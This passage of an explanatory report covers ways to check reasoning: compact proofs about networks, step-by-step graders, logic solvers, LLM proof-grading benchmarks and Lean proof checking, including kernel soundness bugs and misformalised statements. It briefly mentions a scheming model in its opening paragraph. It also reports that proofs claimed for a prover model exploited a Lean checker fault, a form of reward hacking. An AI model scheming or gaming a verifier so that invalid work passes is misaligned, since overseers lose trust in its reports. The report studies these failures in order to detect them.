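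A commenter on *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* raises another difficulty. An explanation is limited in size, so it would naturally cover whatever most affects the model's performance. But a model that schemes (secretly pursues its own aims while appearing to cooperate) may perform just as well as one that doesn't. The explanation would then have to cover the scheming without also covering everything else that has no effect on performance. Someone who had returned to ARC later commented that the organisation had much clearer answers to most of these questions in 2026. ARC's returning executive director still calls the research "an ambitious bet" in *Returning to ARC*.

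### Short proofs about a network

Other researchers want an actual proof that a network performs well and treat the length of the proof as a sign of how well they understand the network. Suppose a network has to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Running it on all 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible lists proves exactly how accurate it is, but requires no understanding.

Now suppose a researcher finds that the network gives more weight to larger numbers and copies the number with the most weight. The researcher can examine the 2,016 pairs of different numbers and check whether the larger one gets enough weight to outweigh the other three numbers in a list. If it does so only when the numbers differ by at least 2, the explanation covers 15,256,836 of the lists, which proves that the network is at least 90.9% accurate. A better explanation that also covers differences of 1 raises the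 bound to 96.9% with the same number of pairs. In the remaining lists, the largest number appears more than once.

Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and colleagues tested the idea in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). They trained small transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, to find the largest number in a list, then applied 102 proof strategies to networks from 151 random starting points. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the network, and a more accurate understanding gave tighter bounds.

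The main obstacle was that small errors with no apparent structure added up. Suppose an explanation leaves out 100 terms, each of which adds or subtracts 0.01. A proof has to allow for a total error of 1, in case all the signs are the same. If the signs are independent, the total is typically about 0.1. A heuristic argument that assumes independence could therefore give a much tighter estimate than a proof, but it would be wrong if training had made the signs agree.

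### What exactness adds to a judgement

An exact standard can show two checkers where they disagree. Suppose they disagree about whether the first patient's positive test justifies the diagnosis. Both may accept that the positive result multiplies the odds by 11, but if one starts from a 1% chance of disease and the other from 20%, they end at 10% and 73%. They can then find out how common the disease is among such patients instead of arguing about the test. Justification logic can also expose an unstated premise, such as the assumption that only one man can get the job, and a heuristic estimate can expose an omitted relationship, such as the one between n, n + 2 and the multiples of 3.

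Someone still has to choose the starting probability, decide that the report justifies the 40-tonne limit, or judge that no important relationship is missing. The starting probability is often a question of fact that a survey can answer. Whether the report justifies the limit is the original question about good reasons, applied to one small step. The judgment that nothing important is missing is the hardest to check, because it concerns arguments that nobody has offered.

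## Checking reasoning step by step in ordinary language

A checker can go through an argument line by line, as a teacher goes through a pupil's working, even without a formula for what makes an argument good. But the checker needs some way to organise the judgments on individual lines, because a true line may not follow from the lines above it, and an argument may fail to reach its conclusion even if every line follows.

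### A procedure for checking steps

The usual procedure has four stages:

1. Split the reasoning into steps that each make a single claim.
2. Write down what each claim depends on, such as facts in the question, earlier steps or outside knowledge.
3. Judge whether each claim follows from what it depends on.
4. Judge whether the accepted steps together establish the conclusion.

The faulty solution about Jo, who went from page 60 to page 90 of a 210-page book in an hour, makes a good exercise.

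| Step | Claim | Depends on | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 pages are left | The book's length and Jo's current page | Follows |
| 2 | Jo reads −30 pages an hour | Jo's page now and an hour ago | Does not follow, because the subtraction is backwards |
| 3 | Jo reads 30 pages an hour | Step 2 | Does not follow |
| 4 | Jo needs 4 more hours | Steps 1 and 3, and the assumption that Jo's speed stays the same | Follows |

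The claim in step 3 is true, so a checker who compared it only with the facts in the question would accept it and miss the mistake in step 2. The checker would find that mistake by asking where the claim came from. Writing down what each step depends on also shows the assumption in step 4, which is reasonable here but would not be if the last chapters were much harder.

The fourth stage catches a different fault, in which every step is correct but the steps don't support the answer. In an example from *Beyond Correctness* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's GPT-3.5 had to decide whether Fiona was not big. It correctly showed that Anne was big instead, then happened to give the right answer about Fiona.

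Research-level proofs need more elaborate step-by-step checking because they leave out routine steps and rely on theorems from elsewhere. In *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, Sun (2026) built an AI agent that first marks every step "open", then tries to write it out in more detail. For each step, the agent lists what it takes from the proof itself, what it takes from the literature and what it treats as trivial background. It marks the step "verified" only if it can give a proof or a precise source for every outside result and show that the result applies.

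To mark a step "flawed", the agent must point to a specific error and then check again whether the error is real or a quibble about wording. It accepts a proof only when it has verified every step, and rejects one if it confirms a flaw or makes no progress for five rounds in a row. The labels show whether it rejected a proof because a step is wrong or because it could not verify the step.

### People and trained graders

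Someone or something has to judge each step. Experts can do it, but they are expensive and do not always agree. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026), two annotators gave marks out of 7 to 48 solutions to problems from the 2025 US mathematical olympiad. They gave the same mark to 58% of the solutions and were within one point on 85%. Experts may find it easier to judge just whether a proof is correct. The judges in *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025) did this for a large collection of model-written proofs and flagged fewer than 3% as uncertain, although judges who are certain can still disagree.

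Researchers have trained models to imitate expert judgements of reasoning steps, then used those judgements to train other models, an approach they call process supervision. In 2022 Jonathan Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind published *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, which compared feedback on steps with feedback on final answers. The two gave similar accuracy on answers, but reasoning improved only with feedback on steps or from a trained grader that imitated it. Their best method reduced the share of correct answers with reasoning errors to 3.4%, from a previous best of 14.0%.

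A year later, in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI used 800,000 human labels to train a model to grade each step of a solution. They used it to choose among many attempted solutions to each competition math problem. It chose a correct solution for 78% of the problems, more often than a grader trained only on final answers.

Since then, researchers have begun to build step graders that explain their verdicts and work while the model is still reasoning. In *SAFE*, Kwon, Yoon and Hwang (2026) trained such a grader for questions whose answers combine facts from several passages. Each step has to state one relation between two things, such as that a certain person directed a certain film, and the passages have to support it. If they do not, the grader outputs an explanation and the model tries again. They trained the grader on about 3,900 sound chains of steps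 and 7,600 into which another model had inserted an error.

On 3,000 questions, this raised accuracy by 8.8 percentage points over the best alternative. When models checked their own steps instead, average accuracy fell from 76.7% to 75.2%. The project also found that 3% to 14% of questions in the standard collections had no fully supported route to the answer, so a strict step grader would have rejected every solution to them.

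A trained grader may not work well on new tasks. Ospanov and colleagues used two older step graders to pick the best of 16 attempts at marking an olympiad solution, and the picks were little or no better than a majority vote among the attempts.

### Handing the steps to a logic solver

A logic solver is a program that checks whether a conclusion must be true if its premises are true. Its results are exact, but it can only process formal language, so a model first has to translate each reasoning step into that language.

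*LogicTrack* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) has a model write every step in three parts: the premises it uses, any linking assumption (such as "a father is a parent") and the new claim. A second model translates all three for the solver, which combines the premises and the assumption with the opposite of the claim. If these contradict each other, the claim follows from the premises and the assumption, and the step passes.

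In one of the paper's examples, which uses made-up words, Alex is a zumpus, every zumpus is a yumpus, and no yumpus is cold. A model asked whether Alex is cold gave the reason that zumpuses are dull and cannot be cold. This leads to the right answer, but nothing in the premises connects being dull with temperature. The valid next step is that Alex is a yumpus.

Any conclusion follows from contradictory premises, so the method also checks that the premises and assumptions are consistent. It then prompts a model to assess whether the assumptions are acceptable, and combines that assessment with the solver's result in a score. If a step scores below 0.8, the model receives a description of the error and rewrites the step.

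The procedure raised GPT-4o-mini's average accuracy on eight question sets from 70.7% to 78.5%. The share of questions it answered correctly with every step verified rose from 21.5% to 46.6%. However, a finished chain can still include steps that failed verification, because after two failed rewrites the procedure accepts the best-scoring version. The model that judges assumptions is also instructed to be lenient and object only to clear conflicts. If a chain assumed that dull things are never cold, the step about Alex would pass the solver's validity check, and only this lenient judge could reject it.

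Zheng and colleagues' method tests the whole chain of reasoning after the model has finished. GPT-4o translates the premises, steps and conclusion together, and a theorem prover (a program that searches for proofs) labels each step true, false or unknown given the original premises. The method then looks for a complete path by going through the true steps in order, keeping those that add something new, and testing whether they imply the conclusion without using the premises again.

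This separates four kinds of right answer:

- All the steps are true and they reach the conclusion.
- Some steps are not true, but the true ones still reach the conclusion.
- All the steps are true, but they do not reach the conclusion, as with Anne and Fiona.
- Some steps are not true, and the true ones do not reach the conclusion.

Asking GPT-4o to judge the steps directly worked much worse than using the prover. On the three collections of logic problems tested, the prover's labels scored between 84 and 94 out of 100 on a measure of agreement with human labels, while GPT-4o's scored between 45 and 49.

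The published procedure seems to leave a loophole because it compares each step with the original premises and not with the lines before it. A model could list a few irrelevant facts and then assert the correct conclusion. That assertion follows from the premises, so it would count as a true step and complete the path by itself. LogicTrack avoids this problem by testing each claim against the premises the step cites.

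Translation limits both methods. Zheng and colleagues could not process about 1% of cases in two artificial collections and 32% in a third, which people had written in more natural English. The translator sometimes dropped part of a sentence, or translated "either a plant or an animal" in a way that allowed something to be both. The method detects bad translations partly by checking the prover's verdict on the conclusion against the answer key, which is impossible for questions whose answer nobody knows.

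### How often right answers rest on flawed steps

Estimates of how often models reach right answers through flawed reasoning vary widely with the model, the questions and the definition of a flaw. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (Advani, 2026) reports the highest estimates. It examined 10,734 pieces of stated reasoning from three small models, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-7B, and found flawed reasoning behind 50% to 69% of their right answers, depending on the model. In one example, a model calculating 15% of 80 multiplied 80 by 0.2 instead of 0.15, then gave the product as 12 instead of 16, so the two mistakes produced the right answer.

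Three other models scored each step as 1 for correct, 0.5 for partly flawed or 0 for wrong. Advani averaged the scores and called the reasoning flawed if the average was below 0.8, so the result depends on the number of steps. One wrong step in a four-step solution gives an average of 0.75, which counts as flawed. In a ten-step solution, one wrong step gives 0.9, which does not count as flawed even if the conclusion depends on that step. A two-step solution with one minor fault also averages 0.75. The measured rate of flawed reasoning could therefore be too high or too low. The three judges agreed only moderately well in a check of 500 steps, and all were older models that may have misjudged some steps in the same way.

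On school word problems alone, Advani's rates were between 44% and 63%. Uesato and colleagues reported 3.4% on the same collection of problems, counting a solution as flawed if it had even one wrong step. They used a larger model, trained it with feedback on its steps, and had people judge the results. The comparison can't show how much each difference contributed, but it shows that a high rate isn't inevitable.

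Figures for stronger models also depend on the test. GPT-5-nano, the smallest model in OpenAI's GPT-5 family, answered 68.5% of Hu and colleagues' questions correctly, but only 26.1% of the questions had both a correct answer and every step verified. So about 62% of its correct answers included a step that failed the check. Many of those steps may have been sound, since a step also fails if the translation is wrong or the solver can't reach a result. Zheng and colleagues found that more than 96% of DeepSeek-R1's responses on the simplest of their three collections had only true steps and a complete path, though it did less well on the other two. Neither model is among the strongest of late 2026.

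Experiments have also tested whether models need valid intermediate text to reach right answers. In *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2022), Boshi Wang and colleagues gave models worked examples with invalid reasoning before asking them a question. The models kept more than 80% of the performance they had with valid examples. In *Beyond Semantics* (2025), Kaya Stechly and colleagues trained small models to solve problems such as mazes, pairing each problem with intermediate steps from a different one. These models did about as well as ones trained on correct steps, and sometimes better on unfamiliar kinds of problem.

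Models can also recognise some of their own errors. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) found that models often write proofs containing an invalid inference that they reject when they see it alone. This supports judging steps separately. But the fall in accuracy in Kwon and colleagues' test suggests that a model checking its own work may still miss an error it can recognise in isolation.

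### How small errors add up

A checker that is accurate on single steps can be much less accurate on long arguments. Suppose it wrongly rejects 2% of good steps and correctly rejects 80% of bad ones, and that its errors on different steps are independent. It accepts a sound argument of 30 steps only if it accepts every step, which has a probability of

0.98³⁰ ≈ 0.55.

So it rejects 45% of sound arguments. If one of the 30 steps is bad, the checker has to miss that step and accept the other 29, which has a probability of

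0.2 × 0.98²⁹ ≈ 0.11.

If half of all arguments are sound and the rest have one flaw, about 83% of the arguments the checker accepts are sound (0.55 out of 0.55 + 0.11). For the same checker, that share depends heavily on how many of the incoming arguments are sound. It rises to 98% if nine in ten are sound and falls to 35% if only one in ten is.

A checker could avoid some of the false rejections by rechecking every step it rejects, as Sun's agent does. The table is based on the assumption that this recheck reverses 90% of the false rejections and 10% of the correct ones.

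| | One look | Second look at rejected steps |
|---|---|---|
| Sound arguments accepted | 55% | 94% |
| Arguments with one flaw accepted | 11% | 26% |
| Share of accepted arguments that are sound, if half of all arguments are | 83% | 78% |

The second look recovers most of the sound arguments that were rejected at first, but it more than doubles the false acceptances. Whether it is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of error does. It might suit a student who wants feedback better than an engineer who will build something from the result.

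Splitting an argument into more steps also gives the checker more chances to reject it wrongly. If the checker's error rates per step stay the same, it rejects 18% of sound arguments with ten steps and 45% of those with thirty. Finer splitting helps only if the smaller steps are easier to judge by enough to offset this.

### Models as graders of written proofs

Mathematical proofs are a demanding test of step-by-step checking, since they are long, experts can usually agree on whether one is valid, and a single bad step can invalidate the whole proof. Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AdvancedMathBench*, collected 888 model-written proofs of undergraduate and doctoral-level problems. Mathematicians read each proof to the end, because the first mistake is often a harmless slip in notation, and separated fatal errors from ones that a small correction would fix. Models then judged the same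 proofs. The last column of the table applies the models' error rates to a set of proofs, half of them valid.

| Grader | Valid proofs rejected | Invalid proofs accepted | Share of accepted proofs that are valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest effort | 21.1% | 26.7% | 75% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 21.9% | 29.4% | 73% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.0% | 51.0% | 65% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.6% | 62.1% | 61% |

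These rates are probably higher than they would be for ordinary proofs, because Kong and colleagues left out proofs that were easy to judge and kept ones that a model had judged inconsistently across repeated attempts. The results date from July 2026, so newer models may do better. Among the graders, Claude Opus 4.8 rejected almost no valid proofs but accepted more than half of the invalid ones. GPT-5.5 accepted far fewer invalid proofs but often treated a conventional omission as a serious error.

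Graders can also be right for the wrong reason. GPT-5.5 rejected 73.3% of the invalid proofs, but only 55.1% with an explanation that agreed with the experts' analysis. About a quarter of its correct rejections therefore came with a wrong or incomplete explanation of the error. Someone using such an explanation to repair the proof might change a sound step and leave the bad one in place.

Tests that use marks instead of a yes-or-no verdict support the same conclusion, though they do not measure rates of false acceptance. Ospanov and colleagues measured agreement on a scale where 1 means identical marks, 0 means no better than chance, and large differences count more than small ones. Their two annotators scored 0.76. The models they tested scored below 0.70 with a reference solution and marking scheme, and at most 0.53 without them. Several models gave marks that were too high. With the marking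 scheme, Gemini 3 Pro's marks were too high by about 1.4 points out of 7 on average, and Kimi K2.5's by about 2.2.

Two studies from 2025 found similar weaknesses in automatic graders. The grader in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* scored proofs more than a point too high in 10.8% of cases and more than a point too low in 12.2%. It sometimes treated a false central claim as a missing explanation and gave partial credit for an invalid argument. It also made the most errors on solutions by OpenAI's o3, the model it ran on. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* found that an automatic grader's scores correlated highly with those of human experts on 840 solutions, but still recommended using the grader alongside human checking.

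Other results are more encouraging. In *TCSAlgBench* (2026), a proof in theoretical computer science passes if at least two of three GPT-5.5 graders accept it. One author checked ten accepted proofs and found them all correct. This is good evidence that most accepted proofs are right, but if a quarter of them were wrong, a sample of ten would still have about a 6% chance of containing no errors.

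Using a different model as the grader also helps. *TCS-BENCH* (2026) reports that when Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted its own proofs, its verdicts were unanimous in 93.4% of cases, so they did little to separate strong proofs from weak ones. Criticism from another model worked better, ranking a correct proof above an incorrect one between 85% and 90% of the time.

However, the choice of grader can matter a lot. In *LemmaBench* (2026), which tests models on 358 statements from recent research, GPT-5 accepted 12 of Gemini 3 Pro's proofs, while Claude Opus 4.5 accepted 104. Unless the two graders applied different standards of completeness, one of them was wrong about each proof on which they disagreed.

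### Whether stricter checking helps

Sun compared the step-by-step agent with simpler methods on 21 research-level proofs, 11 valid and 10 invalid. When GPT-5.4 read each whole proof in a single pass, it accepted an average of 2.33 invalid proofs and rejected 2.67 valid ones over three trials. The agent accepted no invalid proofs but failed to verify three valid ones. A simpler method that judged one sentence at a time, without recording dependencies, accepted one invalid proof and rejected two valid ones. Both step-by-step methods judged 18 of the 21 proofs correctly, so recording dependencies changed the kinds of errors but not the total number.

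The agent's failures came from conventions that specialists leave unstated. One proof inverted the diagonal entries of a matrix, which requires that none of them be zero. Specialists assume this for these matrices, but the definition in the problem did not guarantee it. A human referee might have just asked the author to add a sentence.

The sample is too small to show that the agent never accepts bad proofs, since a checker that accepted 10% of bad proofs would still have a 35% chance of rejecting all ten. The proofs were also public. Gemini 3.1 Pro judged all 21 correctly when asked to look for flaws or gaps, and Sun suspects it may have learned from published discussion of them.

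Another way to be strict is to check a proof several times and accept it only if it passes every time. Kong and colleagues trained a grader on expert annotations and had it judge each proof eight times. On 94 proofs kept out of training, requiring a pass all eight times reduced the share of invalid proofs accepted from 23.0% to 15.0%, while the share of valid proofs accepted fell only from 81.4% to 79.4%.

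If the eight checks had made independent errors, acceptance of valid proofs would have dropped to about 19% and acceptance of invalid ones almost to zero. Neither happened, so the checks evidently shared most of their errors, much as repeated samples from one model do. As a result, requiring a proof to pass all eight checks rejected few additional valid proofs, but further checks by the same grader would add little.

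### Three withdrawn manuscripts

In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on unsolved mathematical problems. It withdrew three of them, about 0.4%, a day later, according to Retraction Watch. That figure includes only errors found within a day. If 5% of the manuscripts had a fatal flaw and a grader missed flaws as often as GPT-5.5 did in Kong and colleagues' test, the grader would miss about ten flawed manuscripts.

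A wrong sign is about the smallest mistake a proof can contain, and its effect depends on where it occurs. It is easy to correct in a remark that nothing else uses. But suppose a proof needs some quantity to be positive, and the author writes x² + 4 where the calculation gives x² − 4. The first expression is positive for every real number x, while the second is negative when x is 1. Every later line may still follow from the one before it, so a reader who misses the error when checking the proof may find nothing else wrong. A proof checker such as Lean, which checks every line mechanically, will catch the error if the formal version of the proof matches the manuscript.

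## Checking reasoning with a proof checker

Mathematics has the most exact standard in use for a good justification. A theorem is justified if it follows from agreed axioms by agreed rules, and a computer program can test every step. Mathematicians and AI developers run these tests with Lean, a programming language and proof checker. About 45% of OpenAI's 722 manuscripts from October 2026 came with Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean. The three manuscripts that OpenAI withdrew over a sign error had no Lean code.

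### What Lean checks

A Lean file contains statements and proofs written in the same language. This theorem says that if P and Q are both true, then Q and P are both true:

`theorem swap (P Q : Prop) (h : P ∧ Q) : Q ∧ P := ⟨h.2, h.1⟩`

Everything before the symbol := is the statement, in which h stands for a proof of "P and Q". The rest is the proof. It pairs the second part of h, which proves Q, with the first part, which proves P, in that order. Lean would reject the proof if the parts were in the opposite order, because it would then prove "P and Q" instead of "Q and P".

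A small program called the kernel makes this decision. Every expression in Lean has a type, much as a spreadsheet cell may hold a date or a number, and a proof's type is the statement it proves. The kernel works out the proof's type and compares it with the statement. This resembles the formula t:X in justification logic, except that Lean's rules determine whether an expression proves a statement, so nobody has to supply that judgement. The kernel also applies its rules instead of adding them to the premises, so it avoids the Tortoise's regress.

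Authors rarely write long proofs as single expressions. They use tactics, programs that search for an expression the kernel will accept. MIT lecture notes call everything outside the kernel "untrusted search", including code written by a language model. If a tactic or a model makes a mistake, the kernel rejects the result. A model that grades written proofs may accept a bad argument because it sounds convincing, but how an argument sounds has no effect on the kernel's check.

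A proof may also rely on axioms, which Lean accepts without proof. Lean has three standard ones. The first treats two statements as equal if each implies the other. The second allows a proof to pick an element from any collection that isn't empty. The third allows mathematicians to group related things, such as 1/2 and 2/4, and treat them as equal. An author can add other axioms, and if one of them is false, the theorem may be false too.

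### The checks in order

Xena's author lists questions to ask before relying on a Lean proof, and Lean's developers describe a series of increasingly strict tests in The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*. Together they suggest this order:

1. Read the statement and the definitions it uses, and decide whether they mean what the theorem's author intended. Lean cannot do this.
2. Compile the code, which makes Lean process the file and send each proof to the kernel.
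3. List the axioms that the theorem depends on. Authors can write "sorry" in place of a missing proof while they work on something else. Lean warns about this in the theorem itself, but the theorem can look complete if the gap is in an earlier result that it uses. The list of axioms reveals the gap.
4. Recheck the stored proofs with a tool called lean4checker. People can extend Lean with their own programs, and such a program could add a theorem to Lean's records without sending its proof to the kernel. The tool sends every stored proof through the kernel again.
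5. Use a tool called comparator. Someone writes the intended statement in a separate, trusted file. The tool compiles the submitted code in isolation from the rest of the computer, then confirms that the proof establishes the trusted statement and uses only permitted axioms. According to Reservoir, Lean's package index, it can also run nanoda, an independent version of the kernel.

The guide distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which try to mislead the user. It classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious and recommends comparator for them. A model can write such a proof without intending harm, because training that rewards accepted proofs also rewards exploiting a fault in the checker. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes a fault in older versions of Lean that let a tactic report success without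 producing a theorem that the kernel had checked. At least three proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model trained to write Lean proofs, relied on this fault.

A mathematician who knows Lean can usually read a statement quickly if Mathlib, Lean's main library, already contains the definitions it uses. Otherwise, reading it can take a lot of work. Xena gives the example of a draft statement of the Hodge conjecture, a Millennium Prize problem in geometry, that needs more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib. Axiom Math's formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library. Some of these define the sporadic groups, which fit no general family. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked these definitions carefully.

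Compiling can also require a powerful computer. When Anthropic produced 13 million lines of Lean code proving Fermat's Last Theorem, it asked Xena's author to examine them. The author's computer ran out of memory. Anthropic then lent a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the code compiled on it.

### A false disproof that Lean accepted

The Collatz conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding 1 when it is odd. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" with no missing steps. Lean accepted it, and so did a week-old version of nanoda, but the proof was wrong.

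In *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, skybrian quotes an explanation of the fault by Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator. Some definitions in Lean take parameters. For example, "numbers" is the parameter in "list of numbers". When the rest of a certain kind of definition didn't use a parameter, the kernel dropped that parameter while building an auxiliary definition and so never checked it. Someone could put a meaningless expression there and use it to "prove" a contradiction, and from that any theorem.

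Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it on 28 July. The developers posted a fix within an hour and released a corrected version the same day. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) warns that the fault could also cause comparator to accept an invalid proof. Nanoda didn't have this fault, but an older version had a different one, and the disproof exploited both. Nanoda's developer had fixed that second fault a week before Gopinathan's report, so people who had updated nanoda were protected.

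Proof checkers can share errors, just as language models can. Nanoda's author wrote it independently of Lean's official kernel, so getting it to accept an invalid proof took a second fault. Another checker, lean4lean, had the same fault as the official kernel because the relevant part was copied from it. Two checkers give much more assurance than one only if their developers haven't copied each other's code.

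The fault casts little doubt on ordinary proofs, because exploiting it required a program that sent a malformed definition directly to the kernel, bypassing the part of Lean that normally catches such errors. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* notes that people have also found such faults in Isabelle and many other proof assistants. Once a fault is fixed, anyone can recheck old proofs with the kernel to see which ones fail.

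AI systems now help find these faults. Patrick Hulin used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to find another, which Lean's developers repaired on 22 July. The fault did not affect comparator. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) reports that by September the developers had repaired three faults found through adversarial testing with AI and had added further safeguards.

### How statements go wrong

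Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Xena's author gives this Lean version:

`∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n`

One attempt to state Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean is that for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ is not equal to cⁿ. But Lean's natural numbers include zero. If a, b and c are all 0 and n is 3, both sides equal 0, so the statement is false. It still compiles, because Lean only requires a statement to be meaningful. Requiring a, b and c to be greater than zero fixes the error.

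Anyone who tried to prove the statement would soon discover this misformalisation. A misformalisation that makes a statement easier to prove is more dangerous because Lean will accept the proof. Ammanamanchi and colleagues give an example from a problem about repeating sequences. To express that N is the smallest period, the formalisation assumed that no natural number below N is a period. But shifting a sequence by 0 leaves it unchanged, so 0 counts as a period of every sequence. The assumption is therefore false whenever N is positive, and any conclusion follows from it. A prover could solve the problem without doing any of the intended mathematics.

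Lean's treatment of undefined expressions causes similar trouble. Many operations return a default value where ordinary mathematics gives none. For example, Lean sets 2/0 to 0, and in the natural numbers it sets 2 − 3 to 0. *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) describes a textbook exercise about a set of matrices that contains the product of any two members and the inverse of each member. The exercise is to show that the set contains the identity matrix. It is meant for invertible matrices, but Lean gives a matrix without an inverse the default inverse 0. The set containing only the zero matrix therefore meets the conditions but doesn't contain the identity.

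Finding a proof is partial evidence that the statement is right. Xena describes Axiom Math's proof as by far the strongest evidence for its statement of the classification of finite simple groups. A mistake in defining one of the sporadic groups would probably leave a real group off the list, making the classification false and so impossible to prove. But a statement that is too weak can still be proved, so a proof doesn't rule out that kind of mistake.

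Of the 290 OpenAI results that Xena's author counts as having Lean code, about 38, or 13%, had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. For example, one paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI had not claimed that Lean had checked the conjecture, but a reader who saw only that the paper came with Lean code could easily have assumed so.

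Experts make mistakes too. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026) spent ten months formalising the main theorems of 50 papers from a leading journal. They reviewed every statement by hand and then had Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol look for errors.

| Result of the AI audits | Statements |
|---|---|
| No significant problem | 32 |
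| Mistake in the formalisation | 11 |
| Missing assumption in the published paper | 7 |

People who knew both Lean and the mathematics had missed the 11 mistakes despite careful review. Most of the missing assumptions in the papers were trivial. One paper gives an upper bound for a positive quantity that includes the factor log ℓ. If ℓ is 1, the bound is 0, so the theorem needs the condition that ℓ is at least 2. Specialists would supply this condition without noticing, but in Lean someone has to write it down.

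Browning and colleagues repaired the errors before releasing the statements, and by October nobody had reported another error. By then other groups had submitted accepted proofs of 40 of the 50 statements. Those 40 are therefore true as written, though one of them could still be weaker than the published theorem.

Another collection, FormalConjectures, had 3,604 formal statements and 511 merged corrections of misformalisations by October 2026, or about one correction for every seven statements. This ratio suggests that misformalisation is common even in actively maintained collections, though it isn't an error rate, since a statement may need more than one correction and some errors remain undiscovered.

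Programs can find some of these errors automatically. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran a set of checks on about 10,000 problems from five widely used collections and their variants, with many problems appearing in more than one variant. They got 4,833 warnings, most of which flagged a risk, such as division by something that might be zero. In 398 cases the program also produced a machine-checkable demonstration of a fault, such as a counterexample to the theorem or a contradiction among its assumptions.

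### How accurately models translate

Zhang and colleagues measured how often models correctly translate theorem statements into Lean, without asking for proofs. They took 227 statements from four university textbooks and accepted a translation if it compiled and both GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave it at least 9 out of 10 for accuracy.

A GPT-5.2 agent with access to Lean and a search tool produced 198 translations that compiled, but the two judges accepted only 131. Three people reviewed the other 67 and found 54 of them inaccurate by majority vote. So at least 27% of the translations that compiled stated something different from the textbook.

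Giving the model Lean's error messages led to more translations that the judges accepted, but also to more misformalisations. Without tools, GPT-5.2 wrote 54 translations that compiled, of which the judges accepted 45 and rejected 9. With the error messages and the chance to try again, it wrote 203 that compiled, of which the judges accepted 127 and rejected 76. A model can remove an error message by correcting its translation or by changing what the statement means, and Lean can't distinguish between the two.

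Newer models do much better. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 had no tools, yet more than 94% of their translations compiled. GPT-5.2, acting as the judge, accepted translations of 83% of the statements for each model and rejected 54 translations in total. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol reviewed the rejections more closely, classed only 4 as translation errors, and attributed most of the rest to mistakes by the judge. Opus was reviewing some of its own work, but Lean also proved nine pairs of translations equivalent even though GPT-5.2 had given the two translations in each pair different verdicts.

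Zhang and colleagues explain the change with a calculation. Suppose a judge rejects 10% of accurate translations and accepts 10% of inaccurate ones. If 30% of the translations are inaccurate, the share of rejections that are correct is

(0.3 × 0.9) ÷ (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1) ≈ 79%.

If only 1% are inaccurate, the share falls to about 8%. As translators improve, most of an unchanged judge's alarms become false. The newer models' true error rate is still unknown, because nobody reviewed the translations that GPT-5.2 accepted.

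Models have more trouble identifying exactly what is wrong with a translation. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (Feng, Mao and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 460 pairs of informal and formal statements, with the relevant context. Each model had to match phrases in the two versions and label each match as accurate or not. One pair came from an algebra textbook that uses F for either the real or the complex numbers. The formal version covered only the complex numbers, and a widely used collection had included it without anyone noticing the error. The best model at finding such defects, GPT-6 Astra, found every defect in only 34.3% of the faulty translations.

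Feng and colleagues also removed the context from some pairs so that nobody could tell whether the translation was right. The best model correctly classified 28.2% of these pairs as lacking enough information and usually gave a definite verdict on the others. This is a serious weakness in a checker, because "not enough information" is often the correct answer.

Instead of asking a model for its opinion, researchers can test what a statement implies. In *The Faithfulness Gap*, Mohammad and Sheikh (2026) have a model list consequences that the original statement should and should not have, translate them into Lean and try to prove them from the formal statement. For example, the misstated Fermat theorem implies that 0³ + 0³ is not 0³, which the real theorem does not. On a collection of 2,183 pairs, the method caught 89.6% of the inaccurate translations, compared with 63.3% for a model judge,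 and raised false alarms on 3.0% of the accurate ones. Translating the consequences can also introduce errors, though a short consequence should usually be easier to translate than a whole theorem.

Large translations of mathematics into Lean can contain serious errors when AI systems do most of the checking. In the spring of 2026 Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean. It had checked the translations for accuracy, but mainly with other AI systems. *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) quotes Lean users who found problems. Meta had reported formalising 56% of the target statements in one book, but a user who went through them could not find one without a fatal error. Another user said that the algebraic geometry translation had proved exactly what was already in Mathlib and failed on everything else.

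### A proved theorem with an unchecked argument

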